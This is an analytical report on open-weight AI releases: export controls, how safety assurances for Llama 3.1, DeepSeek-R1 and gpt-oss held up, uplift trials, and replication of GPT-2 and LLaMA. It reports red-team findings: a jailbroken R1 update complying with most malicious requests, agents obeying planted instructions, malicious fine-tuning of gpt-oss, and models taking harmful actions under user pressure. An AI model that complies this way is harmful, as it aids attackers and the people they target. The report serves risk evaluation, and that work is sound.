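| DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s | The controls did not prevent a strong model | Washington had allowed H800 sales until 2023 and has since banned them |
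| V3 needed little computing | Scarcity forced DeepSeek to innovate | Good engineers cut costs everywhere, and American companies were doing the same |
| DeepSeek is helping Huawei design chips | The controls are creating a rival to Nvidia | DeepSeek would prefer Nvidia's chips and is losing time |
| Chinese models are a few months behind | The gap is too small to justify the cost | Without the controls there might be no gap |

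Assessments of the controls also use different standards. If the purpose was to stop China from building models near the frontier, the controls had failed by January 2025. If it was to make such models slower and more expensive to build, R1 was not a fair test, because DeepSeek still had, by Amodei's guess, a third to a half as many chips as the big American companies when it trained the model. Amodei also denied the central claim of the Brookings argument, that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's efficiency. Comparing how fast Chinese and American developers reduce the computing needed to reach a given score would be one way to check this claim. If scarcity drives efficiency, the Chinese developers should improve faster, and should have begun to do so after 2022.

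The November rule is a better test of whether computing power limits Chinese AI, because it affects some Chinese companies more than others. The Maybank analyst expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best, since they invested early in data centres inside China. Moonshot and MiniMax own less data-centre capacity and would have to rent it from those rivals. If computing power is the limit, the two start-ups should fall behind the three larger companies, and all five should fall further behind American companies.

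Suppose that Moonshot and Alibaba both trail the frontier by four months today, and that a year from now Moonshot trails by nine and Alibaba by six. The extra delay for the company that depended on renting is:

(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 months

A supporter of the controls could reasonably attribute much of that delay to the rule, unless something else had set Moonshot back more that year, such as losing access to American models it had been distilling. The opposite result would support the critics, particularly if Moonshot kept its four-month lag while training on Huawei's chips. If Beijing suddenly let the H200s in from Hong Kong, neither side could learn much from the comparison. Large models take months to train, so the first useful evidence is likely to come in 2027, the last year of the period Amodei named.

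## Did assurances that a release added no serious danger survive outside testing?

Outside testing has not disproved Meta's assurance about Llama 3.1 or OpenAI's about gpt-oss, but both covered less than they seemed to. DeepSeek's assurance about R1 held up worst. The company described training meant to make the model harmless, yet US government evaluators got an updated version to comply with most of their malicious requests.

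A safety assurance can fail in at least three ways. It is false if the model was already dangerous in the way the developer denied. It is narrow if it holds only for the users, tasks or comparison that the developer tested. It is overtaken if it was right at release but later events made it unreliable, for example because people found better ways to use the same model.

### Meta's trials of Llama 3.1

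Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta tested whether it would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious attack plan. Some teams had no scientific training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams had only the internet. The rest also had a Llama model that could search the web, run calculations and consult hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success.

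The teams with Llama did not do significantly better overall, with either of the two model sizes Meta tried, or on chemical or biological plans considered separately. Meta concluded that the release had a low risk of adding to the danger from such weapons.

"No significant uplift" can mean that the model didn't help, or that the study was too small to detect the help it gave. Meta says it calculated the sample size it needed in advance, but it doesn't report the number of teams or the size of the difference alongside this result. Readers therefore can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed. The specialists judged only written plans, so the study didn't test whether anyone could have carried one out.

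Meta published more detail about hacking in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which describes a test of 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half were novices with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a hacking exercise using only the internet, then an hour on a different exercise of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase.

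Everyone worked without the model first, so the novices may have improved simply by practising, but some people were short of time in the second hour, which could have hidden a benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects. The results are reasonable evidence that Llama didn't turn beginners into capable hackers, but they are also consistent with it saving some of them a useful amount of time.

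Meta's other hacking tests were also reassuring. When Llama worked alone against a test network, it found open services but never broke in. Four human graders rated its persuasiveness in simulated conversations with phishing victims at 2.62 out of 5, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model that anyone could already pay to use. Llama beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20% at exploiting flaws in very small programs, but Wan and colleagues did not consider this a breakthrough.

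The Center for AI Policy complained that Meta had tested only the version of Llama with its safeguards in place. That complaint does not apply to the phishing test, for which Wan and colleagues used a version without safety training. Meta did not make clear in its description of the chemical and biological study whether the version tested there had safeguards.

Outsiders later tested Llama's knowledge of biology. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the 405B model scored below human experts on all seven tests with an expert baseline. Its best score was 45.4%, against a baseline of 79%. Oddly, it also scored below the far smaller 8B version on five of the seven. These scores could understate its knowledge if it refused some questions or gave answers in the wrong format.

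### RAND's objection

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagreed with assurances like Meta's. They argued that Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon.

Much of Brent and McKelvey's argument concerns tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye whether cells are healthy. Many safety assessments assume that an amateur can't get this from a chatbot. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic commentary, describes RAND's main counterexample, the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but learned enough from the internet to carry out difficult chemistry and build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey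 concluded that much so-called tacit knowledge can be broken down into skills that a text can explain. They then questioned the three models about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

RAND and Meta measured different things, so their findings are compatible. Suppose specialists give a team's plan 40 points out of 100 when the team uses only the internet, and 41 when it also uses Llama. The uplift is one point, even if all of Llama's advice was accurate. Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, and their paper doesn't report anyone following the models' instructions in a laboratory.

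Breivik's case suggests, as RAND argues, that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work from text. But he did it without a language model, so his case is also evidence that the internet was already enough for some people. Brent and McKelvey could reply that he had to solve many unexpected problems, and that a model that answers follow-up questions might help most with those.

The two closed models passed the same test, so a person who wanted this guidance in 2024 did not need Llama. However, only OpenAI and Anthropic could still add filters afterwards.

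*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already made the opposing case when Brent and McKelvey posted a first version of their paper in June 2025. It concluded that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet, and pointed out that an attacker has to produce, test and release a biological agent as well as learn about it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier uplift studies and their weaknesses. One of these studies, from RAND itself, had also found no significant effect.

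RAND's paper gives good reason to distrust assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a guaranteed barrier. It doesn't show that Meta's assurance was false, because that was about the help Llama gave beyond what the internet already offered.

### DeepSeek-R1's untested safeguards

DeepSeek gave outsiders much less to check. Its January 2025 paper included no uplift trial or other measurement of dangerous abilities. DeepSeek added a safety assessment to the version that the journal *Nature* published that September, eight months after the release. In it, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

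The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models the same month. It tested R1-0528, a May 2025 update to R1, with openly malicious requests and a common technique for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

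The evaluators worked for a government that was competing with China over AI, so other groups should repeat the tests, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. It matters most to companies that rely on R1 to refuse bad requests in their products, and less for skilled attackers, who can remove the safeguards anyway.

The model's abilities matter more in their hands. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that R1 scored 76.9% on one biology test, well above V3, its base model. Training the model to reason about mathematics and programming had apparently also made it better at laboratory problems. This doesn't show that R1 gave anyone meaningful help with a weapon, but it is the kind of result that DeepSeek could have looked for before publishing the weights.

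### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI wanted to know what gpt-oss could do if someone retrained it for harm. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a method they call malicious fine-tuning to try to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible, which they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to excel at biology and another at hacking, and kept both private.

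Wallace and colleagues first tested whether either version reached "High" on OpenAI's scale of dangerous abilities. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had already rated its closed model o3 below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High even if a capable attacker altered it.

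Wallace and colleagues also examined whether gpt-oss gave people anything they couldn't already download, by comparing it with R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored about as well as gpt-oss did before malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version generally scored highest, but usually by little. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do.

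These conclusions are independent. A model could be far more capable than every other open model and still too weak to count as High, or it could count as High and add almost no danger because equally dangerous models were already available. OpenAI needed both conclusions, and Wallace and colleagues warned developers not to rely on the comparison with other open models alone. The baseline included R1-0528, for example, although DeepSeek had published no comparable tests of it.

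The first conclusion is inferred in two steps: the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, and o3 was below High. Neither step had much room for error in biology. On four more tests run with help from SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI was also already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology the month before it released gpt-oss.

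The margin was wider in hacking. Every model scored zero on simulations of a whole computer network unless it received hints, and the extra training barely improved gpt-oss. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live system would risk being noticed.

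OpenAI also tested one of its precautions, which was to roughly halve the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction, and their biology scores were about the same. The precaution had therefore achieved little, but Wallace and colleagues suggested that attackers might also gain little by putting the material back.

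OpenAI compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that it had not fine-tuned in this way, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over what attackers could already build. But OpenAI used little training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR and other outside groups to review its method. METR read an early draft, a description of the training data, and records of a trial run on o4-mini, then made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight, probably because METR counted one as only partly addressed.

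METR had marked six recommendations as urgent and was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated the models' performance and added training material that resembled the test more closely. These changes made the worst-case estimate more credible.

The sixth was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not publish them or share them with METR. This gap is serious because the first conclusion depends on o3 being below High. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time. The exception was a test about finding errors in laboratory procedures. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether a slightly better score on that test would have changed the rating.

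OpenAI limited METR to recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's published account and had METR remove a reference to the earlier draft. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. It did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review supports the testing method but not the decision to publish.

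The review also left out some plausible routes to a more dangerous model. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from that version without paying for most of the work.

### gpt-oss beside the models of 2026

Reflection compared its Beam model with twelve other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these results for gpt-oss as OpenAI published it, with its safeguards in place.

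| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology requests it refused | 61.3% | Muse Glimmer 77.1%, Beam 64.6%, all others 35.9% or less |
| Harmful requests about biological weapons it refused or redirected | 78.1% | From 24.4% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) to 87.4% (Muse Glimmer) |
| Simulated tasks in which it took a harmful action under pressure from a user | 47.0% | From 4.4% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) to 52.7% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |

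More than a year after its release, gpt-oss refused dangerous biology questions more often than most newer open models. It did badly on tasks where it could use tools and a malicious user kept pressing it to act, although those tasks did not involve weapons or hacking. Reflection has an interest in making Beam look good, and gpt-oss was one of the three models that judged the refusals in the first row, so small differences in that row mean little.

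None of these results tests OpenAI's worst-case assurance, which allowed for an attacker removing the safeguards. Knowledge scores are more relevant. On a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models beat the expert reference score of 31%, scoring from 48.3% to 61%. Five newer models, none of them gpt-oss, scored at least 60%.

OpenAI's second conclusion therefore still holds. Without gpt-oss, people could still download several models with more knowledge about handling pathogens. But this is reassuring only about gpt-oss, because open models as a group have become more capable and an attacker could choose any of them.

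It is harder to say whether the first conclusion still holds. The weights have not changed since August 2025, but someone fine-tuning them today could use better tools and learn from stronger models. OpenAI had named limited data and simple tools as reasons its estimate might be too low. Reflection did not try to make gpt-oss more dangerous, so its results are not enough to tell. The PromptLock ransomware, which ran on gpt-oss, is not enough either, because a program can use a model for ordinary coding that falls far short of High.

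### Good answers and failed experiments

Open models now beat experts on written tests about pathogens. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether models could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked by themselves on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

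Three of the tasks formed the main test. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The models' excellent scores are consistent with the participants' failures. The questions on a written test are well posed, usually by an expert, and the score depends only on the answers. In the laboratory, a beginner has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not have noticed. Four in ten participants with access to the models never uploaded a photograph for advice. Both groups named YouTube as their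 most helpful resource, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after seeing somebody do it.

Small errors also add up over a long procedure. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model gives correct advice on 80% of them, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, a beginner who follows every instruction perfectly succeeds with probability:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

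An expert who catches and corrects half of the mistakes has the right instructions 90% of the time, so the probability rises to:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

So the same model, with the same test score, would be about three times as useful to the expert. People can retry real procedures, as they could in this trial, but a beginner who can't tell which step went wrong gains less from another attempt.

The trial doesn't prove that the models gave no help. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, even if they didn't finish.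 A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but a very large one is unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

The trial is useful evidence about gpt-oss, although the participants did not use it. They had access to o3, which was about as good at biology as the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss, and to some stronger models. If those models didn't make novices much more successful, gpt-oss probably wouldn't have either. OpenAI defines High in terms of help for novices, so a trial like this comes closer to testing the definition than a written exam does.

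The results also support one part of RAND's argument, Brent and McKelvey's view that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many assessments suppose. More than half of the participants without a language model learned to grow cells, a task that people often assume requires a mentor. But they did so using only the internet, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder tasks.

Results from such trials depend on whom the researchers recruit and what they use for comparison. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that before testing, developers should describe the attacker they have in mind, including their skills, money and time. The human trials of these models and their successors differ on most of these points.

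| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, chemical and biological planning | Teams of two with little or moderate training | Internet alone | 6 hours | No significant uplift |
| Llama 3.1, hacking | 62 Meta employees | The same people without the model | 1 hour each way | No significant uplift |
| Closed models of 2025, laboratory work | 153 novices | Internet alone | 8 weeks | No significant uplift on the main test |
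| Beam and Kimi K3, biological planning | 20 people without a science or technical education | One model against the other | 5 hours | 17 of 20 scored zero |

None of these tests covers a trained biologist or an organised group with months to work. The last one, which Reflection ran before releasing Beam, can't measure uplift because every participant used a model. People using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and people using Beam averaged 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 accounts for most of the difference. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The low scores are consistent with that, but a comparison with a group using only the internet would have been a much better check.

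### False, narrow or overtaken

| Assurance | Judgement in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 gives no significant uplift for chemical or biological attacks | Narrow: it covers short planning exercises by people with limited training |
| Llama 3.1 gives no significant uplift for hacking | Narrow: the study could detect only large effects |
| DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless | True as a description of the training, false if it implied that the model would reliably refuse |
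| gpt-oss stays below High after malicious fine-tuning | Plausible when made, but outsiders can't check the threshold; undecided for today's methods |
| gpt-oss does not substantially advance what open models can do | Supported when made, and still true |
| The best models are far below expert hackers | Reasonable when OpenAI wrote it in 2025; overtaken by 2026 |

Wallace and colleagues offered the last assurance, which was about the whole field, as background to their hacking tests. Within a year, as Zhang notes, Anthropic was withholding a model called Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. This does not make OpenAI's measurements of gpt-oss wrong, but they are not a sound basis for judging what a new open model can do.

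Developers may find it harder to give such assurances in future. Zhang quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers of open-weight models face the same doubt, but unlike Anthropic they cannot restrict a model after releasing it.

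## How much sooner did each release put a capability in other hands?

The releases probably put capabilities in other hands months sooner, rather than years. Comparable models were already available when OpenAI published gpt-oss, but the largest LLaMA may have had no clear open rival from another developer for about six months. These estimates assume that rival models would have appeared on the same dates without these releases. That is doubtful for GPT-2 and LLaMA, because people built the rivals partly from what OpenAI and Meta had published.

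### Counting the months

Suppose a company publishes a model in January, and a rival would have published an equally good one in April whatever the company did. From April onwards, people could have used the rival's model for the same purposes. The January release is then responsible only for what they did in the three months before that:

attributable effect = months brought forward × effect per month

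Say that fraudsters use the model to steal an extra $2 million a month. With gaps of 3 months and 18 months, the release is responsible for:

3 × $2 million = $6 million

18 × $2 million = $36 million

Benefits are counted the same way. If the model also saves small businesses $5 million a month, the release accounts for $15 million in savings if the gap is three months and $90 million if it is 18 months.

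The formula leaves out effects that continue after the rival arrives. A release decision can change norms. In August 2019 OpenAI noted that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had explicitly adopted staged releases like its own, and that the start-up AI21 had published only a small version of its text generator. People also keep the skills they learn. Connor Leahy, who tried to copy GPT-2 as a student in 2019, later co-founded EleutherAI, which published GPT-J. A release can also change competition. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu et al., 2024) describes a dataset that was made to imitate LLaMA's and later helped train models from Snowflake, Salesforce and the Allen Institute.

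### What counts as an equal model?

A developer can copy a method by training a model of the same design and size in roughly the same way, but the copy may score lower than the original on tests. Even a copy that matches the original's scores may be less useful.

*Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) compares OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 with copies that Thomas trained at home. Some of the copies predicted test text better than the original, but they followed instructions worse after the same fine-tuning on instructions. Thomas suspected that OpenAI had trained its model on far more text than a model of that size is supposed to need.

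Claims of fast replication often don't distinguish between these achievements, so the last column of this timeline does.

| Original | Copy or rival | Date | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | GROVER (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | May 2019 | Design and size, for news articles only |
| GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | June 2019 | Size and most of the method, but not the scores |
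| GPT-2 | Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model | August 2019 | Design, with record scores |
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 (Brown University) | By September 2019 | Method, and scores on most datasets |
| GPT-2 | CTRL (Salesforce) | September 2019 | Size |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | RedPajama dataset | April 2023 | Training data, approximately |
| LLaMA | MPT-7B (MosaicML) | May 2023 | Scores of the smallest LLaMA |
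| LLaMA | OpenLLaMA 7B (Berkeley) | June 2023 | Method and average score of the smallest LLaMA |
| LLaMA | Falcon-40B (United Arab Emirates) | By June 2023 | Scores of the largest LLaMA, on one version of one test |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Better scores on most tests |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | TinyZero (Berkeley) | January 2025 | Training method, on simple puzzles |
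| DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | March 2025 | Scores, by Alibaba's account |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Already available | Scores on most of OpenAI's biology tests |

### The copies of GPT-2

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, introduced GROVER three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. It had GPT-2's design, and its largest version had the same 1.5 billion parameters. Training took two weeks on 256 processor cores that rented for 30 cents an hour each:

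256 × 24 × 14 × $0.30 ≈ $25,800

GROVER wrote only news articles, but it was good at the misuse OpenAI feared most. When it rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers' average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Zellers and colleagues gave the large version only to researchers at first, so the public didn't get this ability immediately.

Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a full-size copy in June, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Leahy estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that it had taken about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800, plus a large amount of free computing from Google. The copy performed far worse than OpenAI's model, but Leahy had not evaluated it properly, and the gap became clear only when OpenAI helped with the tests. The test scores measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

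| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

In an *Addendum*, Leahy judged the copy to produce worse text than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. OpenAI's paper had left out some training settings, so Leahy had to guess them. The mistakes seemed easy to fix, though, and Leahy thought somebody could save computing power by starting from the flawed copy. Leahy decided not to publish it.

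Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, did better than Leahy that summer, though neither had experience of language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported prediction scores similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, using about $50,000 of computing at cloud prices. They published the weights. Unlike Leahy, they had started from GROVER's code and kept most of its settings, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. They did not test whether people would find the copy as useful as the original.

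Large companies needed such help less. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) used 512 Nvidia chips to train a GPT-2-style model more than five times as large as the original. The model set records on two standard tests. Nvidia published the code but apparently kept the weights private, judging by Salesforce's paper *CTRL*, which in September 2019 described its own smaller model, with 1.63 billion parameters, as the largest yet released. Users could steer CTRL with labels, including invented web addresses. Given the address of a non-existent CNN story, for example, it wrote a matching article.

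By September 2019, anyone could download a general-purpose model of GPT-2's size, so OpenAI's release of the full model that November made the capability available little or no sooner. Withholding the weights from February had delayed access by six or seven months, somewhat less than the nine months the staged release lasted.

### LLaMA's smallest and largest versions

LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, so several groups set out to make a version businesses could use. The RedPajama dataset was announced on 17 April, less than two months after LLaMA, according to a software developer's blog (Willison, 2023). A week later, Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) stated that the goal was to retrain the whole LLaMA family under an open licence.

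That proved harder than collecting the data. Meta had described each source in about a paragraph, without specifying which snapshots of the web it used or how it filtered them. Weber and colleagues also trained on an older supercomputer whose chips lacked a number format that helps keep training stable. They produced models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, while the largest LLaMA had 65 billion. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points lower than its LLaMA counterpart on a broad set of tests. A version they trained to follow instructions scored higher than that LLaMA model, which had no such training.

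MosaicML was the first to match the smallest LLaMA. Its MPT-7B came out on 5 May, according to Willison, ten weeks after LLaMA. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports that training took 9.5 days and cost about $200,000. MPT-7B and the smallest LLaMA each scored highest on six of 12 tasks.

OpenLLaMA followed Meta's method more closely. Its first preview, on 3 May, had been trained on only a fifth of the planned text, so the replication should not be dated from then. The finished 7-billion-parameter version appeared on 7 June, according to Featherless' *openlm-research/open_llama_7b* (2023). In the tests reported in openlm-research's *OpenLLaMA*, LLaMA and its copy both averaged 0.55 at that size and 0.57 at 13 billion parameters. But the older GPT-J averaged 0.52, so the tests hardly separated good models from mediocre ones. The team had also removed two tests on which OpenLLaMA did suspiciously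 well, perhaps because the questions were in its training data.

Whether anyone had matched the largest LLaMA by June depends on how a multiple-choice exam is scored. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three ways of scoring the same questions. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by 52.7% to 48.8% when scoring used the probabilities of the full answers. LLaMA won by 63.6% to 55.8% when scoring used only the probabilities of the letters A to D, and it also won when the models had to write the letter. Christopher Manning's remark that the United Arab Emirates had already published a better model than LLaMA was therefore disputable.

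People who wanted a capable open chatbot still depended on LLaMA. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) ranked models on a test of chat answers, and the six best open models were all fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, most with about 30 billion parameters. The best of them scored 7.12 out of 10, behind GPT-3.5 at 7.94 and GPT-4 at 8.99.

Meta replaced the largest LLaMA with Llama 2 in July, but if it had wanted to keep LLaMA private, it might not have published Llama 2 either. The clearest rival from another developer was Falcon-180B, released in early September. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) described it as better than Llama 2. The leak therefore made the smallest LLaMA's capabilities available about ten weeks sooner, and the largest's perhaps five or six months sooner.

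Cost probably explains most of the difference. Training a 65-billion-parameter model takes almost ten times as much computing as training MPT-7B on the same amount of text, and would cost about $2 million at MosaicML's prices. Few volunteers or universities could afford that, even with Meta's published method.

### Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the base versions of V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, before conversational training. V3 scored higher on most tests, particularly in mathematics, programming and languages other than English. Meta's release therefore preceded an equally capable open model by at most about five months. For users with less demanding needs, the lead was shorter or non-existent. Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba's Qwen 72B topped Hugging Face's new ranking of open models in June 2024, a month before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

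Reports that researchers had "reproduced" R1 appeared within days of its release. The best known was about TinyZero, a 3-billion-parameter model that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained for about $30. They used the same kind of trial and error that had produced R1-Zero, and the model learned to check its own attempts. But it learned only to solve number puzzles and did not match R1 across mathematics, programming and science. The researchers had reproduced part of DeepSeek's method, and they needed DeepSeek's paper to do it but not its weights.

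Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a more serious rival to DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba reported in March 2025 that the model scored about as well as R1, which would put DeepSeek less than two months ahead. But similar scores on a few tests don't prove that the much smaller model was as useful, so DeepSeek's lead may have been longer.

On most of OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss scored about the same as the best existing Chinese open models, so its release hardly sped up access to biology capabilities. But gpt-oss-120b is less than a fifth of R1's size and runs on much cheaper hardware. For people who had only such hardware, the release may have made useful abilities available some months sooner.

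### Does withholding a model buy time?

Gokaslan and colleagues thought OpenAI's delay was futile because, if two students could copy GPT-2, so could an overwhelming number of other people. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have done it. OpenAI conceded in November 2019 that motivated groups could copy unreleased language models. Developers can also lose control of weights they mean to withhold. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

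The opposing argument is that OpenAI and Meta caused much of the copying by showing what was possible and publishing tools and methods that others could use. Jack Clark later came to think that withholding GPT-2 had spurred people to copy it. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* admitted that secrecy could no longer work because the company had already described GPT-2 and published a smaller version. The Brown students used OpenAI's tool for turning text into tokens and followed its recipe for choosing web pages. Nvidia trained its model partly on GROVER's news articles and an imitation of OpenAI's data. Four years later, MosaicML and the OpenLLaMA team both used RedPajama, which existed only because Meta had described LLaMA's data.

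The copies of GPT-2 and the smallest LLaMA fit this second argument well. They show that withholding weights delays others only briefly once the method is public, especially if the model is small, but they can't show that similar models would have appeared just as soon if OpenAI and Meta had published nothing.

Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss better fit the argument that withholding a model is futile. DeepSeek-V3 was not a copy of Llama 3.1, since it uses only a small share of its parameters at a time and Llama 3.1 uses all of them. The Chinese rivals to gpt-oss came out before it, so they can't have depended on it.

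R1 offers evidence for both sides. TinyZero followed DeepSeek's paper, but Alibaba had published a preview of QwQ two months before R1, so it clearly hadn't relied on that paper. OpenAI had kept both the weights and the training method of o1 private, yet the review *LLMs4All* (2025) puts R1 level with o1 in reasoning. If withholding both delayed rivals by only months, a developer would have to conceal the model altogether to delay them much longer, which is hard to do while selling it. A defender of withholding can reply that a few months may still matter, and that o1's public success showed other developers which approach to try.

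Computing also gets cheaper, so keeping a model secret offers less protection each year. Willison (2024) reported that a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. OpenAI published that version on the first day. The version it withheld has about 12 times as many parameters and would cost considerably more to train, though people sometimes cite the $20 as the price of copying "GPT-2".

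A delay can also hinder defenders if they need the model. Zellers and colleagues found that GROVER could detect its own articles 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors, and argued that developers should release their generators for this reason. OpenAI's detection results for GPT-2 suggested that defenders may not need the generator. Zellers and colleagues also shared their large model with researchers first, so defenders could start work before the weights were public.

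## Who later changed their minds about these decisions, and why?

Jack Clark, who had defended OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, wrote in 2024 that the company had expected misuse too soon and had probably provoked people into copying the model. Nathan Lambert, a long-standing defender of open models, conceded in October 2026 that he had understated how disruptive AI hacking would be. Both changed their views largely because of what had happened since. OpenAI's leaders turned against openness in 2023 and partly back towards it in 2025, and competition was a large part of the reason both times.

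### Clark's verdict on GPT-2

In June 2024, Clark used an issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, to check OpenAI's 2019 predictions against events. He found that every use the company had listed, good and bad, had come about, but mostly with much better models released far later. The malicious uses had so far been less significant than he had expected, and he wrote that "the internet still has integrity".

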